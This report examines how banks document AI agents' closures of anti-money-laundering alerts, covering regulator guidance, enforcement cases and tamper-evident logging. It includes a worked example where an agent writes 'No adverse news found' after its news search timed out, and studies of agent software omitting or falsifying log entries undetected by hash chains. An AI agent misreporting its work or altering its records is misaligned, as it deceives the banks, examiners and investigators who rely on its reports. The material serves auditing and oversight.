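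Four days later, the Association of Banks in Singapore released its own handbook on safeguards for generative AI. It drew on more than 30 uses at member banks and covered two in detail: writing code, and extracting and summarising information from documents. The second resembles drafting a case note, so a bank could reuse the safeguards for checking a summary against its source. But in document summarisation someone has already chosen the document, whereas an agent investigating an alert also chooses what to look up. Its summary can match every record it retrieved and still leave out an important one that it didn't retrieve. For the garden centre, the bank would also have to check whether the agent retrieved last year's individual deposits.

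Other MAS work on agents focuses on transactions made for customers, whereas a bank's own alert-investigating agent moves no money. On 3 July 2026 MAS and a group of companies published a white paper proposing a framework for agents that carry out financial tasks, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). The white paper includes lessons on how customers' agents can transact safely, according to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*. In November MAS proposed a "Know Your Agent" protocol, which would let a bank check the identity and authority of an agent trying to make a transaction for a customer.

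*MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports one principle that does carry over. MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, said on 9 October that institutions must be able to ensure that agents act within a user's instructions, the institution's policies and its risk limits. For the garden centre, the bank would need to show that its policy allowed the agent to close this type of alert. MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful, and the evidence needed to close an alert would be a good subject to raise.

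MAS Notice 626, the anti-money-laundering rules for banks, imposes the binding duty to explain why a particular alert was closed. A bank must inquire, to the extent possible, into the background and purpose of unusual patterns of transactions that have no apparent economic or lawful purpose. It must also document its findings so that it can give them to the authorities if needed. The notice contains no exception for investigations by software. Singapore is stricter than the United States, where a bank need not document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report.

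### The HKMA wants people to stay in charge

The HKMA has written more directly than the other three about AI in money-laundering controls. It began with the *High-level Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, twelve principles for AI of any kind that it sent to banks in November 2019. Under these principles, boards and senior managers are accountable for what the AI does, and the required level of explainability depends on how important the use is. Banks should also keep audit logs and documents that help people investigate when something goes wrong. This is the clearest reference to logs in the four bodies' AI guidance, although the HKMA lets each bank choose which events to record.

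In September 2024 the HKMA asked banks with significant operations in Hong Kong to study using AI to monitor for suspicious activity and to draw up implementation plans. On 22 June 2026 Raymond Chan, its executive director for enforcement and anti-money laundering, sent the June report to all HKMA-authorised institutions with the HKMA's latest circular, *Supporting Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Financial Crime* (Chan, 2026). He told institutions with plans to keep them under review and to report progress when the HKMA asks.

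Neither the circular nor the report is law, but a bank that has given its regulator a plan will find it hard to treat the subject as optional. The HKMA also expects boards and senior managers to show progress over 24 months. Chan writes in the foreword that institutions must be able to explain how their models operate, how they validate outcomes and how they manage bias, drift and over-reliance, all of which a bank could do without examining any individual alert. Drift is a loss of accuracy as conditions change, for example when launderers adopt a new method. Over-reliance means that staff stop checking the AI's results.

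Elsewhere in the report, the HKMA says AI should be explainable to supervisors and internal audit. An auditor reviewing the garden centre's file would need more than a general description of the agent.

The report's case studies show that banks use the word "explainability" loosely. In one, a large bank built a machine-learning model to find shell companies and mule accounts, which criminals use to move money. The model rated 42 percent of customers as high risk when the bank's fixed rules had rated them medium. The bank asked business and risk staff whether the model's results made sense and used generative AI to summarise the warning signs.

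Neither step fully explains a rating. Staff can find a result plausible even when the model reached it for a poor reason. The summary is easier to read than a score, but a second system wrote it to describe the first system's result, so someone has to check that it mentions the factors that raised the score. The bank escalated 70 percent of those customers for investigation, which supports using such a model to find suspicious customers but doesn't show that the accompanying text would satisfy an auditor who asked about one of them.

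The HKMA discusses agents at the end of the report and plans to make them a focus of its programme. It expects the near future to be "supervised augmentation", with agents working as co-pilots beside investigators. People would set the risk appetite, the thresholds for judgement and the escalation routes, while the agent would search data, find connections and challenge assumptions. One bank in the case studies was testing an agent that writes investigation reports, which fits this description. The HKMA doesn't forbid agents that close alerts alone, but they wouldn't fit the description, and a bank that used one would have to explain why it had removed the person from the decision.

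Chan had already acknowledged that AI now sometimes makes decisions instead of just assisting. He told the Asian Financial Forum in January 2026 that if the HKMA finds a problem with a bank's internal controls, it will never accept the excuse that the machine caused it (The Standard, 2026). A case note that reads "Agent closed alert: seasonal trade" comes close to that excuse. At the same event, Chris Yip of BOC Hong Kong said that agents save time but increase the need for staff who understand how the models operate. Banks may therefore have to use some of the time saved on alerts for staff who can answer Chan's questions.

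Schedule 2 to Hong Kong's Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorist Financing Ordinance requires a bank to examine the background and purpose of transactions that are complex, unusually large or unusual in pattern and that have no apparent economic or lawful purpose. The bank must set out its findings in writing. A bank can reasonably treat the duty as not applying when an alert has an obvious explanation, such as the sale of a house. The garden centre's seasonal trade is only a partial explanation, because it doesn't show why the business used two branches on one day, and the bank can't know whether there was a good reason until someone looks. It is safer to write down findings whenever an alert needed investigation, which takes little extra work with an agent.

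### One file for four sets of expectations

FATF does not examine banks' records, so a bank meets FATF's standards by complying with the national laws based on its Recommendations. The table combines the AI guidance with the money-laundering rules because neither is sufficient alone.

| Body | Binding or not | Explanation owed | Logs mentioned | Human review | Agents covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
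| FATF | Recommendations commit countries, which then bind banks; the 2021 report is advisory | Results of inquiries into unusual transactions | Results of analysis, but no agent log | Favours combining software with human experts | No |
| FCA | Guide: no. Money Laundering Regulations: yes | What the monitoring system can and can't do; background and purpose of unusual transactions | No agent log specified | A named senior manager answers for the controls | Only through general rules |
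| MAS | Guidelines: no, with stages in 2027 and 2028. Notice 626: yes | Each system's use, risks and accountable people; documented findings on unusual patterns | Documented findings under Notice 626 | Yes, in proportion to risk | Yes, with a consultation on further guidance in 2027 |
| HKMA | Principles, circular and report: no. Ordinance: yes | How models operate and how the bank validates them; written findings on unusual transactions | Yes, in the 2019 principles | Yes, with agents as supervised co-pilots | Yes, and a future focus |

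Suppose a bank has a customer like the garden centre in each of the three cities and wants one format for its files. It first has to remove the assumption that cash above $10,000 must be reported, because that US rule has no equivalent for ordinary bank deposits in the United Kingdom, Singapore or Hong Kong. A deposit of about $9,000 is therefore not suspicious there merely because of its size. Using two branches on one day is still odd, and so is a large volume of cash if the business normally takes cards. An agent with only the US policy would focus on a threshold that doesn't apply and might never record whether so much cash was normal for the customer.

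The file would have two parts. The first would be the same for every alert and would list the agent's permitted uses, the tools it can call, its test results, its known weaknesses and the manager responsible in that city. The second would explain why this particular alert was closed. If the records supported it, the note might read: "Cash up 6 percent on the same weeks last year, in deposits of similar size. Customer also used both branches last year. No adverse news. Analyst compared the deposits and agreed with the agent's recommendation to close." The event log and the analyst's name would be stored with the note.

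This note is only slightly longer than one that would be enough in the United States. It adds a finding about the branches and evidence that a person considered the reason for closure. For an ordinary closure, it should give supervisors in all three cities the written explanation they need. If the customer had not used both branches last year, the note should include that fact and the bank's reason for closing the alert anyway.

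The common file is no longer enough if the agent closes the alert without an analyst. Even with the same facts in the note and a complete log, the file would show a process that differs from the HKMA's supervised co-pilot. In Singapore, the bank would have to use its risk assessment to justify the missing review. In London, the reporting officer would have to defend a decision that nobody at the bank had considered individually. The bank might have a good case in all three cities if its testing were strong and the agent could close only a few simple alert types. It would have to make that case in the first part of the file, because more detail about the garden centre's deposits would not help.

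Supervisors also want some information that the record of a closed alert can't provide. In the UK, the bank must complete its risk assessment for new technology before it introduces the agent. MAS's inventory covers every use of AI in the institution, and the Hong Kong progress reports cover the bank's whole plan. The HKMA also wants evidence that AI improves detection and doesn't just save time. To provide it, the bank would have to recheck a sample of the agent's closures to estimate its error rate, then compare that with human analysts' error rate on similar alerts.

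## Penalties and findings over badly documented alert closures

An agent's error rate is hard to judge without a human one to compare it with, and human analysts have sometimes closed alerts very badly. In two US cases, against CommunityBank of Texas in 2021 and Rabobank's Californian subsidiary in 2018, staff cleared alerts that nobody had properly investigated, and both banks had rules or habits that made this seem normal.

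### How CommunityBank cleared its alerts

CommunityBank had three analysts, who each struggled to review about 100 alerts a day, according to Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Assesses Civil Penalty Against CommunityBank of Texas for AML Program Weaknesses* (2021). In an eight-hour day, that leaves 4.8 minutes per alert. The analysts were supposed to pass anything suspicious to a committee, which decided whether to file a SAR.

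The bank coped partly by reviewing less. Its compliance officer exempted some customers because their activity was "well-known", and several were later arrested for or convicted of financial crimes, according to the law firm Willkie (2021). In 2019 alone, the bank eliminated 1,000 alerts without reviewing them or documenting why, according to the credit-union association NAFCU. On some accounts, analysts closed alerts without analysing the activity that had triggered them, using a pre-set reason that Willkie quotes: "a SAR was previously filed and is not due for review at this time."

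That reason can be valid if the bank has already reported the activity and set a date to review it, since it may not need to investigate every new alert in between. But an analyst can only know that the activity is the same by comparing the new transactions with those in the earlier report. A customer reported for cash deposits might since have started wiring money abroad. CommunityBank's analysts had the sentence ready before they looked at anything, so including it in a file was no evidence that they had made the comparison.

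FinCEN imposed an $8 million penalty in December 2021, with credit for $1 million that the bank owed the OCC. FinCEN's acting director, Himamauli Das, said the bank's failures had enabled crime by depriving regulators and law enforcement of financial intelligence. FinCEN's order also mentions that "outside examiners" had approved the bank's programme during the five years when it was deficient.

Sampling may explain part of that. Suppose the analysts together handled 300 alerts a day for 250 working days, or 75,000 a year. The 1,000 eliminated alerts would be 1.3 percent of the total, and a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about one time in four. If the eliminated alerts had disappeared from the system that holds the case files, a tester who sampled from that system would never find one. Whether the investigator is a person or an AI agent, it is safer to start from the monitoring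 system's list of alerts and check that each has a matching investigation.

### Rabobank's list of customers who needed no review

Rabobank, National Association had at least 100 branches in California, some near the Mexican border. In the statement of facts attached to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2018), it admitted that during parts of 2011 three people reviewed about 2,300 alerts a month. That is about 37 each per day, assuming 21 working days a month, which is far fewer than at CommunityBank. Managers set a daily clearance rate that the head of the unit knew staff could not meet while investigating properly. This shows that the reviews were inadequate, which the workload alone would not.

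To meet the target, the bank used a "Verified List". Managers told staff that customers on the list needed no further review, even if their activity had changed since the bank verified it. According to the Department of Justice's *Bank Pleads Guilty; Pays Historic Penalty for Concealing Anti-Money Laundering Failures*, this applied even when the transactions had generated an internal alert. The list grew from fewer than ten customers in 2009 to more than 1,000 by 2012. High-risk customers, including one of the Calexico branch's biggest depositors, carried out at least $100 million in suspicious transactions, and the bank did not file SARs or close their accounts in time.

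A second policy covered cash that customers took into Mexico. Anyone who carries more than $10,000 in cash across the US border must report it. Some customers said they withdrew smaller amounts to avoid this report, and the bank accepted that as a reason not to file a SAR, even though these customers came close to admitting structuring.

For one business in Tecate, the stated reason conflicted with the bank's own records. From about 2009 to 2012, various people withdrew more than $1 million a year from the business's accounts, often $9,500 at a time and at different times on the same day. The bank had filed SARs on this customer's structuring between 2004 and 2009, but it filed none from 2010 until August 2012, although the pattern continued. By the time it closed the account in July 2013, the structured withdrawals had reached at least $7.3 million. An analyst who read the earlier SARs would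 have seen that the bank had already reported the same behaviour as suspicious.

Two managers at the bank told the OCC about the problems. During an examination that began in late 2012, the newly hired head of compliance told the examiners that the programme was deficient. Her colleagues barred her from speaking further with the OCC and put her on leave, and the bank later dismissed her. They also misled the examiners about a consultant's critical reports, which the bank handed over in April 2013 after several requests. A second manager took her concerns to the OCC that month and was demoted about two weeks later.

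Rabobank pleaded guilty in 2018 to conspiring to obstruct that examination. It agreed to forfeit $368,701,259, the value of the suspicious transactions it had reported late or not at all. Prosecutors and the bank jointly recommended a $500,000 fine and two years' probation. They asked for no outside monitor because the bank had already made substantial changes to its programme.

For a bank that uses an AI agent, the obstruction is as relevant as the closures. The agent's event log may contain embarrassing material, such as a failed search that the agent treated as a clean result, but telling an examiner that the log doesn't exist would be much worse than handing it over.

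### A finding without a penalty in Hong Kong

Supervisors also find unjustified closures during routine work that never leads to an order. The HKMA's *Regulatory feedback and updates*, a training presentation from March 2026, lists "Alert clearance without sufficient justification" in its feedback from a review of high-end money laundering, which is laundering through wealthy customers' accounts, often using shell companies and complex ownership structures. The HKMA doesn't name any banks or say how many alerts were involved, and it states that the presentation is not part of its formal requirements. But Hong Kong law does require banks to put their findings on unusual transactions in writing.

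The same slide mentions over-reliance on what customers say about themselves. The two weaknesses probably often occur together. If a private banker has written in the file that a client's money came from selling a company, the analyst has an easy reason to close the alert. Sufficient justification would presumably require the sale contract or a record of the payment. An AI agent would receive the banker's claim as text, just as it would a verified fact.

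### Backlogs and missing alerts are different failures

Many of the largest penalties concern alerts that nobody had reviewed or that monitoring systems had failed to generate. Better case notes would not have helped in these cases, so a bank misreads them if it cites them as a reason to improve its notes.

Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App, had about 18,000 unreviewed alerts in 2018 and more than 169,000 by 2020, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* (2025). Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days to review an alert and recommend whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). From February 2021 to September 2022, the average time from alert to SAR was 129 days. The regulator found these problems through two examinations and a follow-up investigation. Block paid $40 million and had to hire an independent monitor, according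 to Finance Magnates' *Block Fined $40 Million Over Lapses in Cash App’s Anti-Money Laundering Controls*.

An agent is an obvious way to clear such a backlog. At Starling's reported 17 seconds per alert, one agent would take about 33 days to work through 169,000 alerts in sequence. If analysts had to confirm every closure and each managed 200 a day, ten of them would need about four months. A bank under pressure from its regulator will be tempted to skip the confirmation. It could then turn a backlog, which anyone can see from the dates, into many poor closures that look like finished work, much as happened under Rabobank's clearance targets without any AI.

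FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million in August 2026, partly because the firm's system had not monitored more than 50,000 foreign-currency wires worth over $10 billion in total, according to the law firm Troutman. Because these wires were never monitored, they produced no alerts for an AI agent to investigate.

In March 2026 FinCEN fined the broker-dealer Canaccord Genuity $80 million and suspended $5 million of that pending a review of past activity, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). McGuireWoods' *SEC and FinCEN Hit Broker Dealer for Sweeping AML Compliance Failures* (2026) reports that Canaccord produced surveillance reports and catalogued exceptions, but without meaningful analysis or timely follow-up. This penalty is harder to classify because the problem was less that staff closed alerts for bad reasons than that they did too little with the output. It is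 still a warning for banks that plan to store an agent's complete event log without reviewing it.

### The duty these banks breached

FinCEN fined CommunityBank for wilfully failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme and to report suspicious transactions, not for a documentation gap in a single file. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2022) against USAA Federal Savings Bank likewise cites the programme rule, section 21.21.

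The agencies' October 2025 answer on decisions not to file would therefore have done little to help CommunityBank. It might have excused the bank from writing a reason for each of the 1,000 eliminated alerts, but the bank would still have failed to review them. Poor documentation made that failure harder to defend because the bank could not show that anyone had looked at the alerts.

It is also hard to estimate the penalty for a single bad closure. CommunityBank's $8 million penalty also covered the exempted customers, the weak monitoring system and the unfiled SARs, so dividing it by 1,000 alerts to get $8,000 each is meaningless.

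### Five types of failure and what an agent does to each

The closures at CommunityBank and Rabobank fall into five types. Neither bank used AI agents, so the last two columns of the table are inferences from how agents work.

| Failure | Example | With an agent | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason given | CommunityBank's 1,000 eliminated alerts | Rarer | Easier, by counting alerts without a stored reason |
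| Boilerplate reason | CommunityBank's "a SAR was previously filed" | Likelier | Harder, because the wording varies |
| Reason contradicted by the data | Rabobank's treatment of the Tecate withdrawals | Could go either way | Easier, if the bank stored what the agent retrieved |
| Evidence not consulted | CommunityBank's analysts ignoring the activity behind an alert | Rarer for checks that software enforces | Easier, from the tool calls |
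| Blanket suppression | Rabobank's Verified List; CommunityBank's exemptions | Likelier if it is in the agent's instructions | Easier in the instructions, harder if it happens before the agent starts |

A missing reason is the simplest failure to prevent. An agent can write one in almost no time, and the software can refuse to close an alert while the reason field is empty. But this safeguard would not have stopped CommunityBank from eliminating its 1,000 alerts, because alerts deleted in bulk never reach the agent.

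Boilerplate is harder to detect when an agent writes it. If an analyst pastes the same sentence into hundreds of files, a text search finds them all in seconds, but an agent can give the same thin reason in hundreds of different wordings. An agent closing alerts on three garden centres might write "seasonal trade" for one, "expected spring turnover" for another and "activity consistent with the time of year" for the third. Each note would look specific to its customer, but none would show that the agent had compared the deposits.

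A reviewer can test whether a note explains a closure by imagining it on another alert of the same type. "Activity is consistent with a seasonal business" would be true of almost any garden centre in May, so it doesn't explain why this alert was closed. "Cash up 6 percent on the same weeks last year, in deposits of similar size" would probably be false for another shop. The bank can partly automate the test by requiring certain figures in the note, but an agent can supply accurate figures that are irrelevant to the suspicion.

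It is hard to predict whether an agent will give more or fewer reasons that contradict the data than a human analyst would. It may read all thirteen months of transactions when a tired analyst would skim them, or it may misread a date and fluently state the wrong comparison. With an agent, the bank has the advantage of being able to store the retrieved data beside the note. If the agent writes that last year's deposits were of similar size and the stored transactions include several above $10,000, a simple program can flag the conflict. Rabobank's mistake over the Tecate business was harder to catch. The customer's explanation matched the withdrawals, so comparing figures would not reveal that the bank was wrong to treat it as innocent. A reviewer would have to understand why people structure cash.

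Agents offer the clearest improvement where investigators failed to check relevant evidence. An agent's tool calls show whether it opened the account history, which a human analyst's file may not. The bank can also make certain calls compulsory, for example by blocking closure of the garden centre alert until the agent has retrieved the two same-day deposits, last year's transactions and any earlier SARs. The software should check that each query worked.

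Blanket suppression may be the most dangerous failure to combine with an agent, because one line of instructions can do what Rabobank needed a list and several managers to do. If a bank tells its agent to treat verified cash businesses as low risk, the agent might close every alert on them, whatever the customers have started doing, and write a different plausible reason each time. But if the bank keeps every version of the prompt, an examiner can find the instruction there more easily than a habit that managers passed on by word of mouth.

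Suppression can also develop without anyone intending it. If the agent treats a customer's past closures as evidence of innocence, one wrong closure makes the next more likely, and after a few years the customer is in effect on a verified list. A bank can check for this by measuring how often the agent closes alerts on customers with earlier closures, then rerunning a sample with the earlier dispositions hidden from the agent.

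An agent does remove one cause of bad closures, the shortage of people to investigate. Three analysts with 100 alerts a day each will take shortcuts, whereas a bank can run as many copies of an agent as it is willing to pay for. But if analysts must confirm the results, the bank will be short of people to do that instead. An analyst who confirms 200 closures a day has half as much time for each as CommunityBank's analysts had for each alert, though they also had to find the evidence themselves.

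### Penalties over an agent's closures

None of these orders concerns closures by an AI agent. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) begins its account of civil enforcement with the Canaccord penalty, which covers conduct from March 2018 to June 2024. A new order could appear at any time, so a bank should check the regulators' lists of enforcement actions before telling its board that no regulator has yet acted over an agent's closures.

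Even if no penalty so far involved an agent, that would be little evidence that agents close alerts well, because penalties can come years after the conduct. FinCEN's order against Canaccord came 21 months after the conduct ended and eight years after it began. Rabobank pleaded guilty almost five years after it obstructed its examiners. FIS put its agent on general sale in October 2026, so if that agent or a similar one is closing alerts badly now, the first penalty may not come before 2028. By then the bank could have several years of closures to explain, many of them made by versions of the agent that it no longer runs.

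## Recording an agent's investigation step by step

Once a bank stops running a version of its agent, it can explain the alerts that version closed only from what software recorded at the time. Ordinary software logs are seldom enough, because engineers keep them mainly to find out why a program is slow or has crashed. A log may show that a database query succeeded but not the query's text or its results.

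*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between covering an action and being able to recover it. A log that lists a query without its terms and results covers the action, but nobody can reconstruct what happened from it. The paper also shows that if a log lacks a field on which a policy depends, no one can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many other events it records. It therefore makes sense to start from the bank's own policy when choosing which fields to log.

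### What the log should contain

The log starts with the alert's number, the transactions that triggered it and the version of the monitoring rule. The version matters because banks adjust their rules. If this bank later raised the lower limit of its cash filter from $7,000 to $9,500, the garden centre's same-day deposits of $8,900 and $9,300 would no longer trigger an alert, and a reviewer who saw only the new rule might wonder why there had been one.

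The bank should next record the versions of the agent, the model and the prompt, since it can change any of them separately. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes conventions for recording what software does, has one field for the model requested and another for the model that responded. In the examples in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the requested model is "gpt-4" and the responding model is "gpt-4-0613". A few months later, "gpt-4" may refer to a different version, so a bank should record both names. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, would also record the versions of the tool descriptions and of controls such as the approval step. Rewording the description of the news search tool could change how often the agent uses it.

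The settings include the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum length of its output. The log should also record the time limit for each tool and the number of retries the software allows.

When the agent searches the bank's policy library, it usually receives excerpts rather than whole documents. The log should record those excerpts and the version of the document they came from. Otherwise a reviewer can't tell, for example, whether the agent received the general rule on seasonal businesses without the exception for same-day deposits.

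The log needs to record every tool call, including failed, repeated and blocked ones, with the exact query, the start and end times, the full result and any error. Small details of a query can change what the agent finds. For example, a search for deposits above $10,000 would miss all nine. Many systems return long results in pages, so the log should show whether the agent received all of last year's transactions or only the first hundred.

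Full results also help a bank find out why an agent missed something. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) had agents trace funds from 24 real cryptocurrency incidents and logged every call with its parameters and response. With GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, the agent's queries returned about 85 percent of the relevant transfers on average. The logs show which of these transfers the agent left out of its answer. A bank can fix missing searches by making certain queries compulsory, but if the agent retrieved last year's deposits and ignored them, the bank would have to change the model, the prompt or the types of alert the agent may close. *AMLBench* also recorded whether each run ended with an answer, reached the step limit or failed. A bank should keep the same record so that reviewers don't mistake an investigation that ran out of steps for a finished one.

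Between tool calls, the model may generate intermediate outputs, such as a summary of thirteen months of transactions. The log should keep these outputs because the model may use them in later steps and repeat any mistakes they contain. The log should also record the model's stated reasoning word for word, although separate tests are needed to check whether that reasoning reflects how the agent reached its decision.

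The proposed and final dispositions need separate fields, as do the agent's draft note and the analyst's edited version. If the system overwrites the draft, the bank can't measure how often analysts correct the agent. The log should also record which analyst opened the case, when, which evidence they viewed, what they changed and what they decided. Time spent is useful but easy to misread, since a case can stay open while the analyst is away. The record of viewed evidence helps to interpret the time spent.

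### What the software must write

A model has no clock, and if someone asks it when it ran a search or which version it is, it can generate a plausible but wrong answer. Software therefore has to record the times, versions, settings, queries, results, errors, reviewers' actions and final disposition. The model supplies only the intermediate outputs, stated reasoning, proposed disposition and draft note, and the software should copy these as first generated rather than ask the model to repeat them later.

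The analyst's confirmation should come from the case-management system the analyst signed in to, not from the agent's program. Zhao gives an invented example in which an agent's chat window logs that a user approved an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching approval. The chat log shows only that someone clicked a button under that user's account. For alerts, the approval should also identify the version of the note the analyst saw, in case the agent revises it later.

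The software that runs an agent and writes its log can also leave things out. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied such programs, including SWE-agent, which is for programming tasks and accepts one tool call at a time. When the model requested several at once, SWE-agent rejected the whole reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of the 28 runs in one set, it dropped replies for this reason or one other. The entries in the saved logs were all true, but they didn't show that anything was missing.

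### The news search that timed out

Suppose the garden centre trades as Larkfield Gardens and its bank requires an analyst to confirm each closure. A shortened log for 19 May 2026 might look like this:

| Entry | Time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Software | Alert received: cash rule version 12, nine deposits, $81,400 |
| 2 | 09:14:02 | Software | Agent version 3.2 started with prompt version 41; temperature 0; tool time limit 10 seconds; no retries |
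| 3 | 09:14:03 | Software | Customer profile: success, 1 record |
| 4 | 09:14:05 | Software | Transactions from 18 April 2025 to 18 May 2026: success, 1,124 records |
| 5 | 09:14:06 | Software | Earlier alerts: success, 0 records |
| 6 | 09:14:07 | Software | Counterparties: success, 38 records |
| 7 | 09:14:18 | Software | News search for "Larkfield Gardens" with "fraud" or "laundering": error, timeout after 10 seconds |
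| 8 | 09:14:19 | Software | Policy on cash alerts, version 7: success, 3 excerpts |
| 9 | 09:14:25 | Model | Proposed disposition: close. Draft note: "Cash up 6 percent on the same weeks last year, in deposits of similar size. No adverse news found." |
| 10 | 10:02:11 | Analyst | Opened the note and the transactions, but not the news search |
| 11 | 10:03:02 | Analyst | Confirmed closure without edits after 51 seconds |
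| 12 | 10:03:02 | Software | Final disposition: closed |

The last sentence of the note is literally true, because the unfinished search found nothing, but readers would take it to mean that the agent had searched the news and found nothing adverse. Entry 7 shows that the search failed, and no later entry shows a successful one, so the agent had no basis for the sentence.

The search in entry 5, for earlier alerts, also returned no records, but it succeeded, so "no earlier alerts" would have been a sound finding. If the log stored only the number of records, the two searches would look the same. Each call therefore needs a status field as well as a result.

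If the news search is one of the bank's required calls, the software can block this closure without interpreting the note. It should check every attempt made before the proposal, because an agent that retried the search and got an answer would be right to rely on that answer. Linking each statement in the note to its evidence could also catch the error.

If someone notices the failure after the bank has closed the alert, an analyst should run the search and add the result as a new entry dated that day. A clean result would support the decision to close the alert, but the log should still show that the bank made that decision without it.

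### How chained hashes expose later changes

Someone embarrassed by entry 7 might want to change its "timeout" to "0 articles". Append-only storage is meant to prevent this by accepting new entries but refusing to alter or delete old ones. If someone gets past that restriction, a hash chain makes the change detectable.

A hash is a short string that a mathematical function calculates from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a design in which the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. For the first entry, the software uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash.

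The table below shows three events from the garden-centre case as if they were the whole log. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, which produces hashes of 64 characters.

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | News search: timeout | GENESIS | 5e1c |
| 2 | Draft note: no adverse news found | 5e1c | b074 |
| 3 | Analyst confirmed closure | b074 | 29fa |

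If someone changes the first entry to "0 articles", recalculating its hash gives, say, c8d3, which doesn't match the stored 5e1c. They could replace the stored hash too, but the second entry would still contain 5e1c. Correcting that would change the second entry's hash, which the third entry contains, so they would have to change every later entry in the log as well.

Someone with full control of the log could recalculate every hash to produce a new chain that verifies, or delete the last entry and leave a shorter chain that still verifies. To detect either, the bank needs a copy of the latest hash where that person can't alter it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents may do, suggests locked cloud storage or a public log. An outside service can also sign the hash with the current time, a method that *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) builds on. An insider could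 still rewrite any entries added since the last copy, so it matters how often the bank makes one.

Recording each step adds little delay. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action. Six tool calls would add about a twentieth of a second, compared with the 17 seconds Starling's agent takes for a whole alert.

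A bank can also use a hash chain and still erase customer data when its storage period ends. The design in *aiAuthZ* calculates each entry's hash from a fingerprint of the stored data instead of the data itself, so the chain still verifies after the data is gone.

### What a hash chain doesn't prove

The chain shows only that nobody has changed an entry since the software wrote it. If the software had written "0 articles" when the news search timed out, the false entry would still have had a valid hash. Dai and colleagues tested this by making an agent's software falsify its own log during 28 runs. The software left out the model's reply in 14 runs and inserted an invented sentence in the other 14, and the hash chain verified in all of them.

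Omissions are harder still to rule out. Zhao gives a short proof that an agent's own records can't establish that the agent always followed a rule. If the agent broke the rule and its software didn't record the violation, the records would look exactly the same as if the agent had complied.

The remedy is a second record that the agent's software doesn't write. Dai and colleagues used a separate program to log the agent's traffic with the model and the processes it started, then checked this log and the agent's log against each other. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In another test, people who read altered logs without a second record noticed 37 percent of the alterations. The tasks were all short programming jobs, so the rates may differ for alert investigations. The advantage of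 a second record should carry over, though, because it doesn't depend on the task.

Banks already have many of these second records. The transaction database can log the queries it receives, and a network gateway can log requests to the news supplier. The agent's log is incomplete if it lacks a query that the database recorded. A query that appears only in the agent's log was either made up or never reached the database. The comparison is more convincing if the team that runs the agent can't edit the other logs.

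A second record would also reveal a version of the news failure that would not show up in the agent's log. Programmers sometimes write tools that return an empty list when a request fails, so that the program can continue. The model would then receive "0 articles", and the agent's log would accurately record that result. Only the gateway's log would show a request with no reply. This is worth testing before launch by disconnecting each source and checking what the agent's log records.

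### Storing the data or a pointer to it

For each tool result, the bank can store either a snapshot, which is a copy of the data as the agent received it, or a pointer to the live system, such as an account number and a date range. A pointer takes almost no space and avoids another copy of the customer's data, but the data it refers to can change. Suppose the garden centre's profile in May listed expected cash of $100,000 a month, and a routine review in September raised the figure to $200,000. An examiner who followed the pointer the next year would see the higher figure and might think the agent had a better reason to close the alert than it did. A news article can also disappear, and a bank can replace the system the pointer refers to.

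Storing a hash of the original result with the pointer would show whether the data had changed, but it couldn't recover the old data. Some databases can return records as they stood at an earlier time. In those, a pointer with an exact time works nearly as well as a snapshot for as long as the bank keeps the history. A pointer is also enough for a policy document if the bank keeps every version.

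A bank should take snapshots of anything the agent relied on that could change. Snapshots of transactions need little storage. At 300 bytes per record, the garden centre's 1,124 transactions take up about 340 kilobytes, and 20,000 such alerts a year would need less than 7 gigabytes. Cheque images and scanned documents take up much more. Privacy is a stronger objection than storage cost, since every snapshot is one more copy of customer data to protect. The bank should therefore restrict who can open them.

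### When several agents share the investigation

Some designs divide the work among several agents. Deloitte, for example, describes one agent that reviews the alert, a second that examines the transactions, and a third that documents the findings and recommends what to do. Information can be lost at each handover. If the second agent also ran the news search and the search failed, the agent might pass on only "News: nothing found". The third agent would copy this into the case note, and its own log would not show the failure because it did not run the search.

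All the agents in an investigation should write to the log under one investigation number, and the log should keep the exact text that each agent passed to the next. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, advises giving each agent its own name and having the calling agent record the handover. Without that record, Nian and colleagues point out, a log may show which agent made a call but not which agent asked for it. The bank would know that the transaction agent retrieved only twelve months of deposits, but not whether it chose that period or followed an instruction.

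### A summary for the examiner

The full log of even this small case would include the text of every prompt and 1,124 transactions, mostly in a format made for computers. An examiner needs something closer to the table above, with entry numbers that refer to the full log. Failed calls should stand out, since someone skimming twelve lines could easily miss the word "timeout".

A fixed program should produce the summary from the log's fields, because a language model might again report the timeout as "no adverse news". Any summary leaves things out, so the bank should still offer the raw log and record who exports it, as Ojewale and colleagues suggest. They also warn that a log records the order of events, not their causes. The garden centre's log proves that the news search failed before the model proposed closure, but it can't show whether a successful search would have changed the proposal.

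### Tracing standards are still changing

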